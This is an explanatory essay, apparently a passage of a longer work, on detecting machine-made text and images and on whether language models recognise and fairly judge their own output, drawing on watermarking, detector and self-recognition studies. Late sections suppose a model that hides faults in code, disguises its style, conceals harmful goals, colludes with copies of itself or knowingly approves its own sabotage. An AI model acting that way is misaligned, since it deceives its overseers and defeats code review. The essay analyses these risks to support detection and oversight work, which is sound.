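Human forgers often know how their work differs from the genuine article. A forger may know that the genuine paper contains linen fibres and that the paper he can afford doesn't. This would help him judge other people's forgeries on the same cheap paper. Craft knowledge is most useful for detection when makers understand flaws in their work that they can't fix.

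Even a correct likelihood ratio can have more than one explanation. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) argues that the same statistic is best for both detecting machine-written text and finding out whether a text was in a model's training data. A famous speech that a model has memorised may look like the model's own work.

### Secret keys

A maker can escape these limits by keeping a secret. Suppose the forger of letters lists an ink colour for every date, choosing each colour at random in the genuine proportions, and then follows the list in its forgeries. To anyone else, the colours look exactly like those of genuine letters, and TV is zero. But the forger can compare a bundle of letters with its list. Each genuine letter has a 46% chance of matching (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), so all the letters in a genuine bundle of 20 would match only about once in 5.5 million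 bundles.

The forger's success in this test is due to case knowledge. An accomplice who found the list could do just as well without ever having forged anything, and the list would not help the forger detect anybody else's letters. The forger's success also doesn't contradict the theory, because the limit depends on what evidence the judge has, and a judge with the list has more evidence.

Watermarks for language models work in a similar way. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) reports that most detection methods resemble the green-list scheme, and *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) sets out a version of it:

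1. Before the model picks each token, the program combines the last few tokens with a secret key to produce a seed for a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. The program raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often.
4. To test a text, someone with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens.

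If half of the vocabulary is green each time, a 200-token text written without the key should contain about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. Fewer than one in 50,000 such texts would contain 130 or more by chance. To someone with the key, watermarked text therefore looks very different from human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues note that the total variation distance can be high for a watermarked model, in which case their upper limit on AUROC is close to 1.

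The green-list scheme leaves traces that people without the key can detect, because it changes how often words appear. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, calls a scheme undetectable if no practical algorithm can tell marked from unmarked output without the key, even with repeated queries to the model. According to *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025), the green-list scheme and several other well-known ones do not meet this definition, though undetectable schemes are possible under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption.

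A developer can separate the ability to mark text from the ability to detect the mark. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023), the model's program signs part of its output with a secret key and hides the signature in the words that follow. Anybody with a second, public key can check for the signature. The developer could give this key to a school, which could then detect the model's essays reliably without knowing anything about how models write.

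Developers can also make a watermark weak on purpose. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) proposes watermarks that are too faint to identify any single text but strong enough to estimate what share of a large collection came from the model. This applies the many-samples argument to protect individual writers.

In the code-review example, a reviewer with the key could tell that a company's model wrote a piece of code, but not whether the code was faulty, because the honest code around it, written by the same model, carries the same mark. To find the hidden fault, the reviewer would still need to know how faulty code differs from sound code.

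## Using a generator to detect machine-made text and images

The transfer argument's third premise is that what a maker learns from its own fakes also applies to other makers' fakes. Researchers can test this by turning a generator (a model that produces text or images) into a detector and giving it other generators' output. The belief that generators make especially good detectors comes largely from one 2019 experiment.

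### Grover

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built Grover, a language model that writes a news article from a headline, a date and the name of a publication. Readers rated its versions of propaganda articles slightly more trustworthy than the human originals, at an average of 2.42 out of 3 compared with 2.19. The researchers then made Grover into a detector.

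1. They trained Grover on 120 gigabytes of news and had it write 10,000 articles to match the headlines and other details of real ones from April 2019.
2. They took a copy of Grover from slightly earlier in its training and added a small component that labels an article "human" or "machine".
3. They trained this copy on 5,000 of the fakes and 5,000 real articles, then tested it on 8,000 others.
4. They did the same with rival models. These included GPT-2, which also writes text, and BERT, which reads text in both directions and fills in missing words but isn't built to write.

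Grover was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for BERT, the best rival. The project's web page, *Grover* (2019), concluded that the best detector of machine-written news is a model that can also write it, because a generator is "most familiar with its own habits, quirks, and traits" and with those of similar models. This is close to the third premise.

The full results are less favourable to generators. Sizes in the table are numbers of weights.

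| Detector | Accuracy on Grover 1.5 billion | On Grover 355 million | On Grover 124 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover, 1.5 billion | 92.0% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Grover, 355 million | 80.8% | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| BERT, 340 million | 73.1% | 75.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 70.1% | 78.0% | 90.3% |
| Grover, 124 million | 70.1% | 80.0% | 89.2% |
| BERT, 110 million | 67.2% | 76.6% | 84.1% |
| GPT-2, 124 million | 66.2% | 71.9% | 83.5% |

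In the famous comparison, a Grover with 1.5 billion weights beats a BERT with 340 million by 19 percentage points. When the two detectors are about the same size, Grover's lead shrinks to 8 points, so more than half of the advantage came from size.

Size also affected accuracy when one Grover model classified text from another. Accuracy was about 90% when the detector and generator were the same size, at least 98% when the generator was smaller, and at most 81% when it was larger. The smallest Grover detected the largest one's articles no better than a medium-sized GPT-2 did, even though the two Grovers had the same design and training data.

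Training on news accounts for much of the rest of Grover's lead. GPT-2 has the same architecture as Grover and also writes text, but it had no special training on news. At 355 million weights, it was 11 points behind Grover on the largest generator's articles. BERT was trained on some news before the test, but going by the paper's training settings, it saw about 13 million passages, compared with about 360 million for Grover. This training could have helped Grover by teaching it what real articles are like (reference knowledge) or by making it resemble the generator it was judging, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

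GPT-2's ability to generate text did not give it a clear advantage over BERT in detecting fake articles. It did worse than BERT on articles from the largest generator and slightly better on those from the medium-sized one. In an easier version of the test, where the detector had to pick the fake from a pair of articles, one real and one fake, the smallest BERT beat the smallest Grover against all three generators.

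Grover also depended on the 5,000 labelled fakes. When the detector trained on only 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover, its accuracy stayed around 50%, which is chance. Filling the shortfall with articles from a smaller Grover raised accuracy to around 78%. So whatever the model had learned by training as a writer was of little use for judging until it had also trained on enough labelled examples. This is a problem for the second premise, that makers can use their knowledge when judging.

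Zellers and colleagues found one way in which a generator might have an advantage as a detector. A program that writes with a language model often discards the least probable words at each step, for example the ones that together have a 4% chance. People sometimes use these words. If a person's choices followed the model's probabilities exactly, each word would have a 96% chance of falling inside the cut-off, and a 100-word passage would have only a 1.7% chance of containing no word outside it (0.96^100). The complete absence of improbable words is therefore a sign of machine writing, but detecting it requires knowing roughly where the cut-off lies. This may give Grover an advantage over BERT, because Grover's probabilities are almost the same as the generator's and BERT's are different.

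This explanation supports the own-work claim better than the third premise, because another generator would have different probabilities and so a different cut-off. Still, a Grover model trained on Grover's fakes recognised news articles by the largest GPT-2 with 96% accuracy, which is evidence of transfer. However, GPT-2 shares Grover's architecture, and Zellers and colleagues don't say whether BERT would have transferred equally well.

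### A detector that was not built to write

OpenAI got a different result in the same year. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect text from GPT-2. RoBERTa fills in missing words, as BERT does, and shares neither GPT-2's architecture nor its way of dividing text into tokens. The fine-tuned model recognised text from the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights, about 95% of the time.

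RoBERTa was also consistently better at detection than a GPT-2 of equal size with the same fine-tuning. Solaiman and colleagues noted that this partly contradicted the Grover result. They suggested that processing text in both directions helps a model detect fakes, even though it is less useful for generating them.

GPT-2's own probabilities were also a poor way to detect its text. When GPT-2 chose each token from the 40 most probable, a detector that flagged text to which GPT-2 assigned a high probability was 83% to 85% accurate. A basic classifier that counted words and pairs of words reached 93% on the largest model's text.

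One explanation for the conflict is that the rival detectors in the Grover study had too little reference knowledge. GPT-2 had enough in OpenAI's test, because the genuine texts came from WebText, the collection of web pages it was trained on. GPT-2 had every advantage that Grover had, but a model that can't write well still beat it at detection.

Grover and its rivals also trained on fewer fakes. They had 5,000, whereas OpenAI's detectors trained on millions, according to *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023). A detector's resemblance to the generator may help most when examples are scarce, since a detector with enough examples can learn the patterns in the generator's output without resembling it. Neither study tested this directly, but together they suggest that the ability to generate text is neither necessary for good detection nor the main source of it.

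Solaiman and colleagues also tested how well a RoBERTa detector trained on text from one of the four sizes of GPT-2 could detect text from the others. A detector trained on the largest model's text was 94% to 97% accurate on all four sizes. Detectors trained on smaller models' text did worse on text from larger ones, which matters when a new, larger model comes out.

A detector based on a generator can be less accurate even when the text comes from a later version of the same generator. After OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, the detector that used the original model's probabilities was only 76% accurate.

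### Reading a generator's probabilities

A text's probability is a crude measure because it depends on the subject as well as the author. The previous section's likelihood ratio also requires the probability that a person would have written the same text, which nobody knows. Mitchell and colleagues' DetectGPT method instead compares the text with slightly different versions of itself.

1. A second model blanks out pairs of words until about 15% of the text is missing, then fills the gaps with words of its own. It does this up to 100 times.
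2. The suspected generator calculates the logarithm of the probability of the original and of each altered version.
3. The program subtracts the average for the altered versions from the figure for the original. A large difference suggests that the generator wrote the text.

If a sentence has a log probability of −50 and its altered versions average −54, the original is about 55 times as probable as a typical altered version (e⁴ ≈ 55), which suggests that this model generated it. People don't choose words by the model's probabilities, so altering a human sentence is about as likely to raise its probability as to lower it. If a human sentence scores −60 and its altered versions score −58, −62 and −61, the original is only about 0.3 above their average.

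DetectGPT, which needed no labelled examples, had an AUROC of 0.95 on news articles from GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of this type. Its AUROC fell to 0.79 on the same model's encyclopedia-style text. DetectGPT did almost as well in German as in English, while the RoBERTa detectors, trained on English text, failed altogether on German news.

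This seems to use the generator's craft knowledge, but the generator doesn't judge the text itself. A program reads the generator's probabilities and applies a rule that Mitchell and colleagues devised. The program needs a generator that will score any text submitted to it, which ChatGPT did not do. Detection performance fell when Mitchell and colleagues used one model to score another's text. *Glimpse* (2024) partly solves the access problem by estimating the probabilities that the owner of a proprietary model does not reveal.

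### Scoring with somebody else's model

In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) made a much larger comparison, using 23 models to detect text from 15 generators with a method like DetectGPT's. Small models were the best all-round detectors. OPT-125M, a model from Meta with 125 million weights, had an AUROC of 0.81 on text from ChatGPT. OPT-6.7B, from the same family but more than 50 times larger, scored 0.58, not far above chance (0.5).

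The likely reason is that a large model also predicts human writing well. It gives human text a high probability and text from smaller models a lower one, so the probabilities for human and machine text overlap or even reverse order. A small model gives human writing low probabilities but gives high ones to text from any model its own size or larger. Partly trained models were also better detectors than the finished versions, presumably because they were less selective in assigning high probabilities.

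In this experiment, models that were better at writing were worse at detecting other models' text, the opposite of what the transfer argument predicts. The finding applies only to this way of using a model. A large model may contain all the information needed to recognise machine text even if this calculation doesn't extract it.

The same experiment gives modest support to the claim that a model is better at detecting its own work. OPT-6.7B detected its own text with an AUROC of 0.91. On that text, related models scored 0.87 to 0.89, the smallest GPT-Neo, which was trained on the same data, scored 0.86, and a GPT-2 of similar size, trained on different data, scored 0.84. Scores fell as the detector became less like the generator, but the unrelated GPT-2 scored only 0.07 below the generator itself. A partly trained model other than the generator sometimes beat it.

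Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) went further in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* and did without the generator entirely. They started from the problem that an unusual prompt can make machine-written text score as surprising. If someone asks ChatGPT for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer will be surprising to any model that isn't given the request, and a simple detector will label it human-written.

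Their solution was to ask how surprising the text is compared with what a machine would typically write at the same points. Binoculars uses two closely related open models and calculates a ratio:

B = (surprise of model 1 at the actual words) / (surprise of model 1 at model 2's predictions)

Both quantities are averages per token. In the capybara passage, the actual words are surprising, but so are the words another model would predict, and the ratio is only 0.73. Binoculars classifies anything below 0.901 as machine-written, so it gets this passage right. A person's word choices are usually more surprising to model 1 than another model's predictions are, which raises the ratio.

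Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's text in several collections while flagging only 0.01% of human text, although neither of its models came from OpenAI. This strongly supports a version of the third premise: language models that learn from similar data share enough patterns that two of them can be used to detect text from a third. But the method depends on a calculation that treats language models as a group, and it doesn't require either of its models, which had only 7 billion weights each, to be good at passing for human.

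### Passing an image back through a generator

For images, researchers have used a different test that measures how closely a generator can reproduce a given picture. Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture. A 2023 method called DIRE uses a diffusion model for this test.

1. It runs the model backwards to find noise from which the model would approximately produce the picture.
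2. It runs the model forwards from that noise to make a reconstruction.
3. It subtracts one picture from the other, and a separate classifier decides from the differences whether the original was real.

A diffusion model tends to reconstruct a diffusion-generated picture almost unchanged because it can make pictures of that kind. A photograph contains details that the model would not have produced, and the reconstruction loses or alters some of them.

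Generators such as Stable Diffusion work on compressed pictures, and a part called the autoencoder does the compressing and expanding. AEROBLADE, a 2024 detection method, passes a picture through the autoencoder alone and measures how much the picture changes, without training a classifier.

DIRE needs labelled pictures to train its classifier and a diffusion model that it can run in both directions. This model can be different from the one that made the fake, as long as it also reproduces other generators' pictures well. AEROBLADE needs the suspected generator's autoencoder or a closely related one. Anyone can download an open model's autoencoder, but only the owner can use a private model's.

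Both methods use a generator's abilities directly, by testing whether that generator could have made the picture. A high score can be misleading, however, because the generator can also reproduce some real pictures, such as a photograph of a clear sky, almost unchanged. It may also alter a fake from a very different generator as much as it would alter a real photograph.

### Detectors and newer generators

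Developers of detectors have to keep up with generators released after they collected their training data. One response is to train a detector against an opponent. RADAR, a method that Hu, Chen and Ho published in 2023, uses one language model to paraphrase machine-written text and another to detect machine-written text. The paraphraser earns a reward when the detector classifies its output as human writing. The detector then trains on the new paraphrases, mixed with human text and unaltered machine text, and the cycle repeats.

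As in a generative adversarial network, the detector doesn't make fakes itself. This training may prepare it for other paraphrasers, but can't expose it to the writing of future generators.

Image detectors have had the most trouble with new generators. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, tested four recent detectors on pictures from OpenAI's GPT Image2 and Google's Nano Banana2. The pictures included natural scenes, receipts, web pages and news pages.

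| Detector | Accuracy on two older collections | GPT Image2 | Nano Banana2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTD | 92% and 97% | 83% | 81% |
| PGC | 98% and 91% | 57% | 73% |
| GAPL | 97% and 97% | 75% | 81% |
| IAPL | 97% and 96% | 70% | 72% |

The new generators caused only part of this decline. Zhang and colleagues also shrank, compressed and slightly blurred every picture to imitate what happens to pictures online. PGC then flagged 81% of the real pictures of natural scenes and objects as fake, an error that better generators could not cause. The collection is also small, with 726 real pictures and 726 fakes from each generator.

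The fakes still contain traces that a detector can learn. Zhang and colleagues trained their own detector on about half of the collection, and it was 88% to 96% accurate on the rest, depending on the generator and the type of picture. This approach requires someone to collect new fakes whenever an important generator appears, and the detector will be unreliable until they do.

*SciFigDetect* (2026) found a similar gap for scientific figures. On average, detectors trained on one generator's figures did much better on that generator's figures than on another's. One detector, PatchFor, correctly classified 98% of real figures and 95% of figures from a GPT model, but only 12% of figures from a Banana model. Such uneven results suggest that detectors learn the marks of particular generators rather than what fakes in general look like.

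### Text detection in late 2026

Detectors of machine-written text are in much better shape. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, author, gave leading language models a single text and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. The models had no examples and no access to the web. On 36,427 documents from 24 collections, the best of them matched Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector that its developers trained for this purpose. (One author works for Pangram's maker, but a bias in its favour would make this result more impressive.)

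Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of texts written entirely by AI. Among 9,687 English texts reliably known to be written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. If 1% of the texts in a similar collection were fake, about 99% of the texts Gemini flagged would be fake, compared with 8% for the detector in the first section's example.

The previous section's limit on detectors implies that the total variation distance between human and machine writing in these collections is at least about 0.97. Machine writing has become far more fluent since GPT-2, but evidently it is still statistically very different from human writing.

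Detection is less reliable when people and models share the work. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote, rewrote or polished the text, the three best models in the full test recognised the AI's part 81% to 83% of the time. Some of the misses are understandable, because one collection counts a text as machine-written even when a model changed only about 2% of its words.

Models' ability to detect AI text has grown quickly along with their general capability. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, did so 94% of the time. Across 61 models, accuracy at identifying the source of both prose and ideas correlated at 0.94 with a general measure of capability. These results are the reverse of what Mireshghallah and colleagues found, probably because Desai and colleagues asked the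 models for a reasoned verdict instead of calculating one from the models' probabilities.

Better models presumably also write more convincing text, so skill at making text may well correlate with skill at detecting it. But general ability could fully explain that correlation, and the study contains some evidence against making text having a special role. In a test with new stories by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both detectors gave Sol's stories the higher AI scores, and Desai and colleagues saw minimal effect from models recognising their own writing.

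The models also had to name the company whose model wrote each text, using texts from 34 models by 11 developers. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, so it can hardly have been much better at recognising its own developer's models than the other two companies' models. It was right for only 20% of texts from the remaining eight developers. GPT-6.1 Sol, also a capable writer, was right for 59% of texts from the three large companies and almost none from the others.

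Desai and colleagues think this pattern comes from exposure to other models' writing. Models now train on web text that includes a lot of machine-written material. One estimate they cite put the machine-written share of the better-quality text at about 31% in August 2026, and the largest companies' models probably wrote much of it. If they are right, a model learns other models' habits from the text it trains on, and a model trained on the same text could learn them without ever having written anything.

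Some models also pick up habits from other companies' models. The three strongest detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude, although Fable 5.2 had correctly attributed most texts by the two previous versions of Kimi to Moonshot. The mistake is consistent with Anthropic's report that Moonshot had trained models on Claude's output, and all three detectors noted Claude's dry wit in Kimi K3's writing. A detector that knows one model's habits can therefore recognize them in a rival's model that learned from it.

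## Can a model recognise its own output?

The transfer argument's second premise is that a maker can use its knowledge when judging. This should be easiest for a language model judging its own writing, because it can calculate how likely it was to write any given text. DetectGPT showed that a program that reads these probabilities can detect the model's text well. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether a model can recognise its own writing when simply asked.

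### Three tests with different answers

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles. Each model then saw one of its own summaries beside one by a person or another model, and had to pick its own. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. The other two also beat chance overall, but Llama 2 couldn't tell its summaries from those of either GPT model.

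All three models did worse when shown one summary at a time and asked whether they had written it. Only GPT-4 showed much ability, and it was strongly biased towards answering no, even for its own summaries.

Fine-tuning on examples from 500 articles greatly improved GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which both became more than 90% accurate on pairs. Models that became better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. As with Grover, the text contained enough information to identify its author, but the models needed labelled examples to use that information well.

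Three months later, in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) reported no consistent self-recognition in any of ten models. They adapted the security questions that companies use to check a customer's identity. Each model wrote questions designed to help it recognise its own answers. All ten models answered the questions without being told their purpose, and each then tried to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

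Davidson and colleagues concluded that models asked to identify their own answer pick whichever one seems best, which can look like self-recognition. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. GPT-3.5 could evidently tell the answers apart, but it usually chose the wrong one. The pattern hardly changed when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written. Choosing the answer that seems best would also explain why Llama 2 failed against the GPT models.

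The models did no better on questions they had written than on other models' questions. They therefore showed no sign of being able to predict what would distinguish their own answers, which also counts against the argument's first premise. Some models exceeded 90% accuracy on a few questions, often because a model had refused to answer or had used unusual formatting.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote 1,000 texts of about 100 words and another 1,000 of about 500 words. Each model then had to name the author of every text from a list of the ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts but received 94.0% of the guesses for short texts and 97.7% for long ones. In the reasoning that was visible, the models often associated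 good writing with these families.

Some models also failed because they could not reliably identify themselves by name. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that did not exist yet, and GLM-4.5 called itself Claude half the time when asked "Who are you?"

The second part of the test avoided this problem by asking each model only whether it had written the text. Average accuracy was 82% on short texts and 72% on long ones. A model that always answered no would have scored 90%, since other models had written nine tenths of the texts.

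That comparison may understate the models' ability. The trusting judge in the first section's table, with 60% hits and 30% false alarms, has a d′ of 0.78 but would be right only 69% of the time here. Bai and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of a model's own texts that it recognises with the share of texts it labels as its own that really are. Every model scored below 30%, but so would the trusting judge, at 28%. The results rule out strong self-recognition, but some of the models could still have a modest ability.

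### Why the results differ

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tried to explain the disagreement by running 21 models through several versions of the test, using summaries, chat replies, answers to safety questions, and code. Models did better with pairs than with single texts, and their accuracy varied greatly with the kind of text. They did very well when the other text came from a weaker model and worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. With pairs, the text a model picked as its own was usually the one it rated higher.

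To allow for differences in quality, St. Amand and colleagues estimated how accurately each model would distinguish its own output from an equally good model's. They measured quality using ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The table gives some of these estimates, where 50% is chance.

| Model | Pairs | Single texts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78% | 51% |
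| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44% | 46% |
| Average of all models | 60% | 54% |

Most models therefore have some ability to recognise their own text beyond what its quality explains, but this ability is usually weak and depends on the format. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well with pairs of texts but barely beat chance on single texts, while GPT-4.1 did better on single texts. Even these estimates may be too high, since St. Amand and colleagues did not control for the length or correctness of the texts.

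Pairs are easier partly because they provide two pieces of evidence instead of one. Under signal detection theory, a judge who is right 54% of the time on single texts, with no bias towards yes or no, should be right about 56% of the time on pairs, which is still well short of 60%. Much of the remaining gap may come from models that say yes or no to nearly everything, which lowers their scores on single texts but can't affect a choice between two.

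These findings largely reconcile the earlier studies. GPT-4 scored 73.5% on pairs of summaries. In some pairs the other summary was written by a person, and all three models found human writing easiest to distinguish from their own. Bai and colleagues used single texts, all written by language models. Length is a less likely explanation, because longer texts did not help the models in their study.

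The high scores after fine-tuning show that models' texts differ and that a model can learn the difference, but not that the model knew its own style beforehand. St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to recognise their own text in one version of the test, and the models generally improved in other versions too, though less reliably on code. But the researchers could also train a model to claim another model's text as its own, and this also carried over to other versions.

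None of these 21 models came out in 2026, and the evidence on newer ones is less direct. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded at naming the companies behind texts in the test by Desai and colleagues, which suggests that it has overcome the confusion about names that Bai and colleagues found. But a model can recognise its own writing in the same way it recognises other models' writing, without any special access to its own.

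### Probabilities that a model doesn't use

The most direct test of the second premise compares a model's answers with its own probabilities. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) made this comparison with a small Llama model in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*. In one task, the model continued passages from sources such as Reddit and the EU's AI Act. It gave its own continuation a higher probability than the real one in 99% of cases, so a program could have identified the model's text that often by always picking the more probable one.

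The model itself did far worse. When it was shown the texts one at a time, it gave a higher probability of "yes, I wrote this" to its own text than to the human one in only 66% of cases. When it was shown them in pairs, its confidence that it had written a text was almost unrelated to how surprising the text was to it (a correlation of −0.04). On three other collections, the model scored 57% where the simple rule would have scored 80%, 61% against 54%, and 52% against 64%.

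The model seems to have relied on style to recognise its own output. At first it distinguished its summaries from other models' quite well, largely because its own were longer. Once Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all texts to the same length, it could still tell its own from people's, but hardly from those of other chat models. The base model, which had been pretrained but not trained to be an assistant, could not recognise its own text at all. This suggests that the chat model learned what an assistant sounds like during the later training.

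Ackerman and Panickssery also found a pattern in the model's internal activity that affected whether it claimed to have written a text. Strengthening the pattern could make the model claim any text, and removing the pattern cut the share of texts it claimed from about half to under 30%. The texts that activated the pattern most were cheerful and conversational.

A larger relative, Llama 3.1 70B, seems much better at telling its own writing from human writing, but not from the base model's. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), it gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own one-sentence summaries, a similar probability for the base model's summaries, and nearly zero for human writing. When G. told it to write as a pirate and later showed it the results without that instruction, the probability was only 0.05. It also gave a low probability for famous texts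 such as the Declaration of Independence, although it had memorised them and could easily predict their wording.

So the model recognises the writing style its developers gave it, which is only a rough guide to whether it wrote a particular text. A model that sabotages code and imitates another programmer's style to hide the fault might therefore later fail to recognise the code as its own.

Models also respond differently to their own text even when nobody asks who wrote it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five models read answers by all five and measured how uncertain each was about the next token. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. In a wider comparison, this effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion weights and strongest in those with about 70 billion. At least in larger models, then, this uncertainty carries information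 about authorship, but a model doesn't necessarily use it when asked who wrote a text.

### Intended and inserted words

A model may have better access to what it meant to say a moment ago. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this in several Claude models by inserting words they hadn't generated into their responses.

1. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind.
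2. Instead of letting the model answer, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply.
3. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that. It usually said that the word was an accident.
4. In other trials, Lindsey added the pattern of internal activity that represents "bread" while the model was reading the original sentence. The model then often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it.

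Adding the pattern after the inserted reply did not have this effect, so the model did more than judge whether "bread" suited the sentence. It seems to have compared the reply with a record of what it had been about to say, and Lindsey had falsified that record. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, but Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable.

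G. and Lindsey found something similar in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to think of a food, started its answer with "Haggis is", and later asked whether someone had supplied the opening. The model tended to say yes, but stopped when they replaced its stored representation of the question with the one it would have formed if they had asked about haggis. The part of this change that involved surprise and uncertainty had no effect by itself, and the rest was enough to reverse the answer. So the model does not use the reaction to its own text that G. and Lindsey had measured earlier when it reports an inserted opening.

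This is case knowledge, because the model still has a trace of planning that particular reply. A reviewer that starts a new session has no such trace, and the studies of self-recognition suggest it will often be unsure whether it wrote the code.

### Knowing one's own habits

Recognising one's own text is different from knowing one's own tendencies. A model might know that it tends to hide faults in date checks but not recognise a particular date check as its own work.

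Models can describe some of their dispositions. Lindsey's survey of earlier research includes an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices. The models described themselves as risk-seeking when asked about their attitude to risk. In another experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o to give randomly chosen weights to different considerations when making decisions. The models could report those weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices.

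Knowing its own habits could help a reviewer more than recognising its own output, because it indicates where to look. Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a different model trained to predict that same behaviour. Song and colleagues replied that models predict any similar model well, and found no extra advantage when a model predicts itself. If they are right, a reviewer may be able to predict a closely related model's habits nearly as well as its own, which would support the third premise for models from the same developer.

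The fourth premise is a bigger concern here, because a model with harmful habits may have a reason to hide them. A model gains little by hiding a preference for risky bets, but a model that plants faults in code will soon lose access to the code if it reveals where it hides them. Lindsey warns that models with better insight into themselves might learn to conceal goals that conflict with their developers' intentions.

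### Would recognising authorship help to find faults?

Authorship is evidence of a fault only if some authors hide faults more often than others. Suppose two models each write half of a company's files, and one hides a fault in 2% of its files and the other in 1%. If a reviewer doesn't know who wrote a file, the chance that it contains a hidden fault is 1.5%. If the reviewer knows for certain that the first model wrote it, the chance rises to 2%, and the reviewer still has to find the fault.

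A model's judgement about who wrote a piece of code may add nothing to its judgement of the code's quality. If it labels code as its own when it judges the code to be good, it may label its own file as another's after noticing a fault, and label another model's file as its own after missing one. In both cases, it noticed or missed the fault before judging who wrote the file.

Recognition could also make a reviewer less useful. St. Amand and colleagues point out that a model that recognises another copy's work might favour that work or collude with the copy. A model that recognised a fault it had hidden could deliberately approve the file containing it.

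Recognition would help most if someone else had tampered with the code. A model that still had a trace of its plans might notice a line it hadn't planned, as Claude noticed the word "bread". If the model had planned the fault itself, the line would match its plans and this check would miss it.

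## Do models judge their own work too kindly?

The transfer argument's fourth premise is that a maker reports what it sees. William Chaloner kept quiet about his method of casting blanks because he hoped to profit from it. A language model with no such motive can still fail to report a fault in its own work because it rates that work too highly.

Suppose a model wrote the login check from the first section, which accepts expired credentials during the last minute before midnight, and now reviews it. Three things could lead it to approve the code:

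- *Shared ignorance.* The model misunderstands how credentials expire. It made the mistake for that reason, and it overlooks the mistake for the same reason.
- *Familiarity.* The code is written the way the model would write it, and the model mistakes this for quality.
- *Commitment.* The model put the code forward earlier in the conversation, and its rating stays in line with that step.

Only commitment clearly violates the fourth premise, because a model that shares the author's ignorance has nothing to report. Most experiments do not separate the three.

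### Why self-preference is hard to measure

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. The main difficulty in measuring it is establishing whether the outputs are equally good. A model that picks its own answer in 80% of comparisons isn't biased if its answers are better 80% of the time.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) tried to allow for this by using human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. They measured how often a model acting as judge agreed with people who preferred its own answer, then subtracted how often it agreed with people who preferred the other answer. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% when they didn't, so its bias score was 0.52, the highest of eight models.

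A fair judge can get a similar score. Suppose a model's answers are better in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and that people and the judge each pick the better answer 90% of the time, whoever wrote it. People will prefer the model's answer in 860 pairs, and the judge will agree on 770 of these (90%). People will prefer the other answer in 140 pairs, but they will be wrong in 95 of these, so the judge will agree on only 50 (36%). The measured bias is the difference between the two rates, 0.54.

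GPT-4 was in a similar position, since people preferred its answer in 88% of the pairs. The same calculation gives a weak model a negative score, and three of the weaker models did appear to underrate themselves. GPT-4 may still have been biased, but we can't tell from the figure of 0.52.

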